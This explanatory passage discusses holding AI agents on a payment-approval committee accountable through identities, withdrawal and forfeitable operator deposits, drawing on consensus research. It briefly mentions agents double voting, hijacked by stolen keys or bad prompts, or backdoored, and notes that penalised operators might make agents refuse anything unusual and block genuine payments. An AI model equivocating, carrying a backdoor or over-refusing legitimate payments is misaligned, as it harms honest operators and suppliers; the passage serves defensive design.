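Stopping the guilty instance removes it from the committee, but its operator can start an identical copy in seconds. Revoking its key works only if the operator can't easily get another one. Haeberlen and colleagues therefore require each node to have a strong identity.

Withdrawing the model affects every agent that runs on it, including those of operators who did nothing wrong. Withdrawal makes sense if the weights contain a backdoor, but not if the cause was a stolen key or a bad prompt. Proof of double voting doesn't reveal the cause, so the company has to investigate before it chooses a remedy.

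A financial penalty can influence an agent's operator even if the agent has no interest in money. Suppose ten companies each run one agent and leave a deposit that they forfeit if their agent signs conflicting votes. Each company then has a reason to protect its agent's key, keep a reliable record of past votes and avoid software that might equivocate. An outside attacker who hijacks an agent loses nothing, because the deposit belongs to the operator. If one company runs all ten agents, it would only be fining itself.

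### When forfeited deposits deter

The deposit has to exceed what an operator can gain by cheating. Suppose a group of dishonest operators can make $1 million by getting two honest agents to release the same funds to different suppliers. The resulting proof identifies at least four of them, so each deposit has to be more than $250,000 for the attack to lose money. If they can repeat the attack five times before anyone compares certificates, each deposit has to be more than $1.25 million.

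The attackers must also still have their deposits when the proof appears. In *The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus*, Budish, Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden (2024) studied when a blockchain can make an attack expensive for the attackers without harming honest participants. The protocol has to produce proof of guilt, get it to honest participants before the attackers withdraw their deposits, and let the honest participants agree on a new state in which the attackers have lost those deposits.

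| Message delay | Honest participants | Attackers' share of the resources | Can a protocol ensure that only the attackers pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known bound | May go offline | One half or more | No |
| Bound holds only after an unknown time | Always active | One third or more | No |
| Known bound | Always active | Less than two thirds | Yes, with deposits |

In the first case, attackers with half the resources can ignore the honest half and build a conflicting history in private. When they publish it, someone who joins later can't tell which half was honest, so a rule that punished the attackers could also punish honest participants if the roles were reversed.

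In the second case, the attackers deal separately with two honest groups that can't reach each other, and the groups confirm conflicting payments. The attackers withdraw their deposits before the groups reconnect, so when the groups discover the conflict and can prove who caused it, there are no deposits left to confiscate.

The protocol for the third case uses two time limits. It normally runs at the speed of the network, but it keeps deposits locked long enough for honest participants to contact one another during an attack, which might take days or weeks and could involve people telephoning each other. The ten companies could likewise hold a departing member's deposit for a month, if they are sure they can compare their records within that time.

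Forfeiture may come too late to undo the damage. Haeberlen and colleagues warn that accountability alone isn't enough when a fault has irreversible effects, such as a cash machine dispensing money. For large payments, the companies could wait until every operator has compared certificates before telling the bank to pay.

The companies could also confiscate deposits for wrong votes, since forged invoices are a more common danger than double voting. But honest operators could lose their deposits if a skilful forgery fooled their agents, so they might set the agents to refuse anything slightly unusual. The committee would then approve fewer forgeries but also block more genuine payments.
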